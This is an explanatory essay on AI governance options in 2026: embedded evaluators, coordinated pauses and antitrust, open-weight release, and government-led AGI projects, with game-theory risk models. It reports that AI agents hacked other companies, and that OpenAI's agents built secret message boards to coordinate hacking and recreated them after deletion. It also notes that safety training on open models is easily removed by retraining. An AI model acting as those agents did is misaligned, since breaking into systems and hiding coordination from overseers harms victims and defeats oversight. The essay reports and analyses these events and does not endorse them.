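Even with good access, evaluators have too much to read. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More staff and time would help, and six people for several months is a clear improvement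 on three people for six days.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

Mark Zuckerberg doubted that the industry needed to slow down at all. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model. Like the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, that delay shows a company holding back. But a delayed launch affects customers, while the signatories of the July letter were worried about AI systems doing research inside the company, which can continue at full speed during the delay.

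The signatories also said that no developer can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each gives 4 to racing while the other slows, 3 to both slowing, 2 to both racing, and 1 to slowing alone. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Being able to see inside the other company does not help, because each would race even if it knew its rival had slowed. For both to slow, they need a penalty for racing, which in practice means a law.

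The developers may rank the outcomes differently. If they fear an uncontrolled race enough, each might rate both slowing down at 4 and racing ahead alone at only 3. Each then wants to slow down as long as it can be sure the other will, and trustworthy inspectors could provide that assurance. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though the companies brought it in to assess risks, not to tell each what the other is doing. Employees' and executives' signatures suggest that many of them rank the outcomes this way, though their companies' investors may not.

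An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model proves dangerous and resume only once it meets safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In the third, they share one auditor and all pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

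Antitrust law treats these versions differently. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products resembles one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court could likewise strike down a pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies on this theory.

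A developer runs little antitrust risk if it pauses on its own judgement or because a law requires it. The risk comes from agreements between developers, including one that relies on a shared auditor, because the developers would still have promised one another to stop. American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so the July letter itself should be safe.

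The government could also protect a slowdown agreement without a new law. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. But President Trump would have to want a slowdown, and he has shown no sign of wanting one. As of early December, no developer had announced an agreement with a rival to limit its pace.

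### Whether the leading companies would gain

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies ask for regulation because it would burden their smaller competitors more. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of compliance makes the worry reasonable. A $10 million audit costs 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

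Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January reads partly as "a positioning statement". Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and has kept making them now that Anthropic leads. That is decent evidence that he means what he says, but Anthropic could still profit from what he proposes.

Whether oversight favours the leading companies depends on the rule. If only the most expensive training runs trigger an audit, as in the FRONTIER Act before Congress, most start-ups will never have to pay for one. A limit on the pace of development would hurt the leaders first, because their competitors could use the time to catch up. A licence is more likely to protect the leaders, especially if they help to write the tests. Embedded evaluators raise the same concern. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree with their chosen partners on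 what counts as adequate access, later rules may adopt those standards, including any limits the two companies preferred.

### Falling behind China

The worry about China applies to a slowdown even more than to licences, and the signatories of the July letter tried to address it by asking for an international effort. Amodei shares the worry. Willison notes that in July Anthropic warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers.

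These two positions can be compatible. If American developers are nine months ahead, they can pause for three months and still be six months ahead, provided their competitors do not speed up. Keeping Chinese developers from copying American models extends the lead, which leaves more time for a pause. But the lead may be short (Anthropic estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at only six to twelve months), and a pause longer than the lead would eliminate it.

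Embedded evaluators cause little delay, so this objection hardly applies to them. But they create a security risk, because every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. At the time, its staff did not yet have employee-like access to Anthropic.

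## Open release as an alternative to central control

Embedded evaluators and licences would add oversight but leave the strongest models with a few developers. Other executives consider that concentration the main danger and want powerful AI to reach as many people as possible. The two sides argued in public in the last week of July 2026.

### The July exchange

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, helped set off the argument over open release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the model reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download its weights (parameters). Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

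On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. On safety, they argue that outsiders can examine an open model for faults, whereas a few closed models become single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

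Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever asking for a ban. He argued that banning American companies from using such models would address neither of his worries. An authoritarian government could still train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, and a ban on legitimate American businesses would probably not stop criminals. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree to them.

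Amodei's seemingly neutral test would be harder for an open model to pass. Anthropic could put Claude Fable 5 on general sale because classifiers blocked its most dangerous uses. An open model with the same abilities would have to pass without classifiers, since users can run it without them. For the strongest models, a mandatory test could therefore have much the same effect as the ban Amodei opposes.

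Mark Zuckerberg published an opinion piece, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, in The Wall Street Journal on 28 July and a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay came days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg promises "personal superintelligence", a highly capable agent that works for each individual. He rejects the goal of a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. In his analogy, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. On this view, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model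 and keep it for itself. Some of the worried employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had this in mind for future models.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, which he regarded as a catastrophe. He supports open release because he expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people see, and he wants many different assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. LeCun also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and someone who shares that doubt will see less danger in releasing them. If he is wrong, his argument for having many assistants still has force, but open release is riskier.

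Nearly everyone in the exchange had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small builders, and that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own computing power. OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. The letter allows for that complaint by distinguishing ordinary distillation from unlawful efforts to copy closed models.

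Washington debated a ban on open models and declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally against restricting access in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and argue that new methods may arrive quickly, but companies, hospitals and ministries take decades to reorganise around them, so society has time to notice harms and respond.

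Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation means trying to keep powerful models away from most people. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and repairing harm, whichever model causes it. They object that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies whose failures then affect everyone.

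Phishing illustrates the case for putting defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers, and a browser can block the fake bank website it links to. These defences work whichever model wrote the email, and also when a person wrote it.

The weakness in the argument is that misuse may spread faster than ordinary adoption, because a criminal can use an AI system without the years of trials, purchasing and staff training that a hospital needs before relying on one. Building resilience also takes money and time, and people who favour it still have to decide what to do about a model that arrives before the defences are ready.

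### What publishing the weights changes

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, could not do the same if Beijing ordered it to, because every existing copy would keep working even if Z.ai took down its download page.

Safeguards on open models are also easier to get around. Classifiers are separate from the model, so a user who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but further training can reverse it. Researchers have shown that it is surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Retraining can require little computing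 power because a user can train a small set of added parameters and leave the original billions unchanged. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* says that adapting a model to a specialised task in this way takes hours on one high-end chip, though the largest models need more hardware.

| Instrument | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer can refuse a customer or cut one off | Nobody can cut off a person who has a copy |
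| Safeguards | The developer screens requests and can update its filters | The user can leave out the filters and train away refusals |
| Contract | The developer can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms | The licence may still set terms, but the developer has to find the user and sue |
| Law | A regulator can order one company to suspend the model | A regulator can stop official downloads and commercial hosting but can't reach every private copy |
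| Ownership | Whoever takes over the developer controls the model | Whoever takes over the developer controls only its next model |

Open release shifts some control from the developer to the user. If a national grid ran on a downloaded model, a foreign developer could not withdraw it or change the price. Companies that rent closed models lack this security. AI Central describes how Anthropic retired two Claude models, forcing every application built on them to switch to another model or stop working. The US order on Fable 5 forced the same choice on foreign customers without warning. The Hindustan Times editorial argues that open models break the dependence on a single supplier that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

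Customers also have some power over developers if they can leave. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

Releasing a model's weights reveals less about it than releasing source code reveals about software, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and methods secret. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Without that information, researchers can test how a model behaves but can't check what data it was trained on.

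Governments can still control some things after a release, including chips, but running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it did. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, and showed it running on two Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of up to about 1,000 gigabytes. The model has to be compressed to fit, because its weights need 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter but 816 at one byte. Export controls might slow a rival developer, but they can hardly stop people from buying the desktop computers needed to run such a model.

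Even the limit on training may be weaker than Amodei suggests. He argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America without American chips. AI Central reports that Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-5, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This shows that China can train a strong model on its own chips, but not that it can overtake the American leaders.

Hosting companies are another point of control, because many businesses would rather rent an open model than buy the machines to run it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face among the platforms that distribute Muse Spark Open's weights. It also lists seven others that run the model for customers. A law could require hosts to check who their customers are and screen for attacks. Such a law would catch careless criminals more often than determined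 ones, who can use their own machines.

Governments can also punish conduct, such as breaking into a computer, whatever tool a person uses. For biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wants stricter limits on producing and distributing harmful materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge.

### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

The claim that wide access balances power depends on defenders gaining at least as much from a model as attackers do. Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that they can. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that Hugging Face used open models against OpenAI's agents because it could not access frontier models that were capable enough. If he is right, the developers' restrictions left the victim of an attack with weaker tools than the attacker had.

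But a model that finds flaws for both attackers and defenders does not necessarily help them equally. A defender has to write a fix and install it everywhere, which can take a hospital or a water company months, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from that conclusion. But The Decoder points out that Amodei has also warned about his own company's models, and that those warnings helped prompt the American ban on them.

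Defenders would have no head start if everyone received each new model at once. Zuckerberg concedes part of this problem and proposes that developers give the US government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that officials can secure critical systems before the public gets access. Anthropic gave its partners a similar head start with Claude Mythos Preview.

In biology the case for open access is much weaker. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines, as the best case for such a defence. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would adjust his open-release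 strategy if examples of harm began to appear.

The historical record is reassuring only if a lack of motive explains it. If a lack of skill has held people back, a model that supplies the skill removes the protection. Zuckerberg's willingness to adjust is also of limited use for open models, because Meta could change its policy on the next release but could not take back the last one. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* makes a related criticism, that he never explains how his framework would handle a harm that people cannot learn from and correct in time, such as an engineered pandemic. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

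Zuckerberg also expects AI agents with different owners to check one another, as competitors do in a market. The same issue of Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking, and recreated them after the company deleted the originals. This is a reason to doubt that many agents will automatically restrain one another, though these agents all came from one developer, and agents with different owners might behave differently.

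### How far open models trail

Open models lag closed ones by roughly four months. Mozilla's September estimate is 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete in half of its attempts. Mozilla also cites a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Hugging Face puts the lag at two to five months, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of a few months in cybersecurity alone. Mozilla and Hugging Face both favour open models, but their figures are consistent with those of Epoch and the British institute.

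Mozilla also finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Progress is unlikely to be that smooth, partly because developers train some open models on the answers of closed ones, which makes it harder for those models to overtake closed models than to follow them.

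The gap also widens whenever a closed developer releases a new model. On 1 September, by Mozilla's count, closed models held the top four places on one widely used index and open models held the next four. In mid-October, Newsroom America relayed a report that closed models held the top eight. These comparisons cover only models that people can use, and developers may have stronger ones in-house, so the public is probably more than four months behind the frontier.

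How much a four-month lag matters depends on the use. A bank that wants cheap coding help can wait. But Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", which implies that people who have only open models are at a real disadvantage. The lag also gives defenders with access to closed models a few months to fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable tool.

### Who has the computing power

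Someone who runs 100,000 copies of a model in a data centre has more power than someone who runs the same model on a desktop computer. Zuckerberg relies on this difference when he writes that the police and the military will use their greater computing power to get more intelligence out of the same models. That advantage may help them stop criminals, but it also means that publishing a model does not by itself make citizens as powerful as a state or a large company. Few people could match the five companies that, by Volker Türk's count, own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

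Meta's own plan would also distribute computing unevenly. Everyone would get a free version, and people who want more would buy it in an auction. Zuckerberg promises that the auction will give them the lowest possible price, but it would still allocate scarce capacity to those who can pay.

Training is even more concentrated. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) observes that the strongest open models come from heavily funded Chinese developers, and cites reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in one funding round. Users can keep the current versions of these models indefinitely but depend on a few companies for new ones.

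Zuckerberg raises a harder problem himself. He imagines an AI system that improves its own efficiency until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing. Suppose that it runs on a share *s* of the world's computing and that everyone else's AI stays as it was. The system would outweigh all the others combined once

100 × *s* > 1 − *s*

which is true as soon as *s* exceeds about 1 per cent. His remedy is for Meta and other companies to devote a significant majority of their computing to people's own goals. In this example even 98 per cent would not be enough, because the remaining 2 per cent would count as 200 against 98. The remedy could work if the public's AI quickly received the same improvements. Zuckerberg also suggests that several developers might reach this point at about the same time and check one another, although he doubts that anyone can count on such systems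 being benevolent.

### Which of Meta's models are open

Meta built its reputation for openness on the Llama models, whose weights it published. In July 2025, as Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported, Zuckerberg began to hedge because of the risks of superintelligence. Its main language models since then have been a mixture:

| Model | Release in 2026 | How people get it |
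|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed at launch, with an early test of programming access for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open weights; a smaller model for agents that run on the user's own machine |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open weights |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | Through Meta's programming interface and its coding tool, Muse Code |

When Meta launched Muse Spark, Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta released an open version six months later and calls it the most powerful open-weight model that any American company has released. But *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes those two models as Meta's most capable to date, and customers use them through Meta's own services.

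This practice is compatible with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he promises only "some" open models. It also shows that he uses "distribution" to mean both access to AI and control over it. A billion people with a free Meta agent would have access, but Meta would still decide what the agent may do and whether to keep offering it. Only people with the weights would be free of that control, and they get a weaker model. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which Meta could not see what users do. This would protect users from surveillance but make it harder for Meta to notice misuse.

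A company that publishes a model makes that decision for everyone, including people who oppose the release. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify it, and that the model passed the company's release criteria. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and check each release against them, but he is the controlling shareholder and can replace those directors.

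## A single government-led project

In a government-led project, a state owns or directs the development of the most capable AI. People usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. Some people want one government to take charge because they fear what a few companies could do with powerful AI. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun have the same fear, but it leads them to want powerful AI in many hands.

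### From an essay to a recommendation to Congress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) points out that the essay relies heavily on speculation. By then, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

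*Situational Awareness* predicts in its chapter *IV. The Project* that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In its scenario, the leading developers "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The paper says the government need not literally nationalise the developers, and expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It admits that this would give companies an unusually large role in a technology it compares to nuclear weapons, whose parts companies make but which they are not allowed to possess in finished form.

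Aschenbrenner presents a single government-led project mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, and thinks a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders already restrain the state's use of force, and he trusts those checks more than a company's board. He also doubts that a private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's parameters. He adds that a single project could use part of its lead for safety work, which competing companies could do only if they all agreed to it.

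He thinks regulation would be too slow, because officials would face life-or-death decisions in a situation that changed every week. He admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

Events have only partly matched Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself, to help push the US government to start a project around 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a coordinating group, but Aschenbrenner's deadline is still more than a year away.

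The idea reached Congress within months of the essay. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. Commissioners were still promoting the idea in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February, but Congress has not set up such a programme.

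*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports the security argument, claiming that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. It adds that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

The need for public funding is a weaker argument for a state project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Investors have committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Private investors already pay for projects of that size, so the case for a public one depends mostly on who would command it and how well it could keep secrets.

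### Public stakes, seizure and compulsory direction

Some executives have said that a government takeover is possible or even desirable. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Sam Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry would be nationalised if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk replied, "Good point." Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes all three.

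By June, Washington was discussing government ownership of AI companies, but mostly as a way to share profits. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50 per cent stakes in the big ones. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes his plan as a one-time tax that the companies would pay in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens.

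President Trump liked part of the idea. On 5 June he told reporters that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In 2025 his administration had taken a 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel, which grew in value from $10 billion to about $50 billion, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Dolan also cites a report by the news site NOTUS that officials had held preliminary talks with people at AI companies, including Altman, about giving up shares voluntarily. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to US sovereign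 funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

Control depends more on the votes attached to the stake than on its size. Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion in June, so 5 per cent would have been worth about $200 billion, or a little under $600 for each American. A shareholder with 5 per cent of the votes can rarely decide anything alone, but a fund with half the shares could block any decision that goes to shareholders, unless the founders held shares with extra votes.

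Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favors small, non-voting government stakes in AI companies. He thinks they could give the companies legitimacy and citizens a return. He also warns of a conflict of interest when one government is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator. If the US government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June 2026, for example, its order against Claude Fable 5 could have raised the value of its own shares. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, with rules to keep politicians away from the AI systems and regulators' decisions. Such a fund would prevent some abuses, but it would leave the government with little more control over AI than it has now.

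Free-market critics reject even this. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer places the proposals in a long series of calls for political control of new technologies, made in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because they called Democrats socialists and now welcome state ownership of companies.

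The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left that the state should seize the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own (Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). When readers took this for a bailout, he replied that he meant expropriation and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare" (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. But a nationalised developer would belong to that same state, so any such plan has to explain who would run the company and who could overrule them.

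American law makes confiscation difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. At June's valuations, buying the three companies would have cost more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

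A government can direct a company without owning it, as Pete Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Kalash counts stakes in companies, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as forms of nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. That definition seems too broad. The Fable 5 order stopped a model from reaching customers, but Anthropic still decided what to train next, whereas the state would decide that in a government-led project.

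### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best formal argument for fewer projects, a game-theory model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

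A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill mostly determines who wins the race, but when it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Every team then chooses the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

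*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

and the risk of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

as long as *μ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams an 80 per cent risk. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win with its precautions in place, so it has less to lose by dropping them.

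The result depends on what the teams know. The next table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. In the second row, *x* is the winner's capability, and in the third, *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. Safety cannot exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk at *μ* = 1, two teams / five teams | Risk at *μ* = 5, two teams / five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 0% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
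| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 56% / 72% | 3.0% / 1.3% |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 42% / 67% | 9.7% / 22% |

Adding teams raises the risk in nearly every case in the table. The exception is the race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. There, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

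In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Having outside evaluators work at several developers could therefore reduce safety if knowledge of one developer's progress reaches another. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and inspectors might make it possible for real developers to agree to slow down.

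In the model, a lone team has no one to race, so it gains nothing by choosing less than total safety and runs no risk of disaster. This result holds only if any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. A real project might take every precaution it knew of and still fail, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

A national project would still have rivals. Suppose that five American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, and the US government merges the five American ones. The number of teams falls from six to two. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*), so the merger makes the race safer unless it more than triples the enmity. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.3, the risk with six teams is 44 per cent. If the merger raised enmity to 1, the risk with two teams would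 be 50 per cent.

### How China might respond

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect an American Manhattan Project to provoke that kind of hostility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI before moving to Meta. They picture the government using the Defense Production Act to collect chips for a compound in the desert, which China could watch by satellite. Many of the project's top researchers would be Chinese nationals.

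Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage an American project before it is finished, because China would be threatened whether or not the Americans kept control of a superintelligence. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons. China could bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, then hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

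"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power knows that its rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, so none makes one. The paper argues that this could delay superintelligence without a lengthy treaty negotiation. To keep the threat from causing a wider war, it recommends that both sides explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities.

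The argument is more about a project's aim than its owner. A private company close to superintelligence should alarm China too. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Public ownership would make the threat more obvious, because China would not have to wonder whether the US president controlled the result. But China might hesitate longer before attacking a government site than before hacking a company.

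The deterrent also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better training method. China might attack a project that was years from success, or fail to notice one that was weeks away.

### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, compares the options more broadly in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It calls the analysis a rough research note and says that nobody should be very confident that centralising is a good idea.

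Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce the pressure on Western companies to race each other, but regulation could do part of that too. Companies also compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research and examining rivals' models for faults, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. A single project would have no Western competitor to do this.

A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might pool its own chips in response, and a large bureaucracy might be slower than several companies. It would also be politically hard to pause a project that Congress had funded to beat China.

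Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a single project, which would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. Forethought replies that a single project would also attract more serious attacks, and that the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Forethought expects merging to make theft harder for most attackers, but is less sure about China, which would try harder and has more resources than almost anyone else.

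Forethought worries most about concentration of power, in which a few people gain so much capability that others can no longer check them. A single project would have no Western rival and would work closely with one president. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because companies sell theirs partly to avoid losing customers to competitors. The public would then fall further behind the people running the project in access to capable AI.

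Better design could limit this. In one version, the central project only trains the base models and tests their safety. Private companies then adapt nearly equivalent models and sell access to them. But only a policy would keep the project out of the market, and Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring it.

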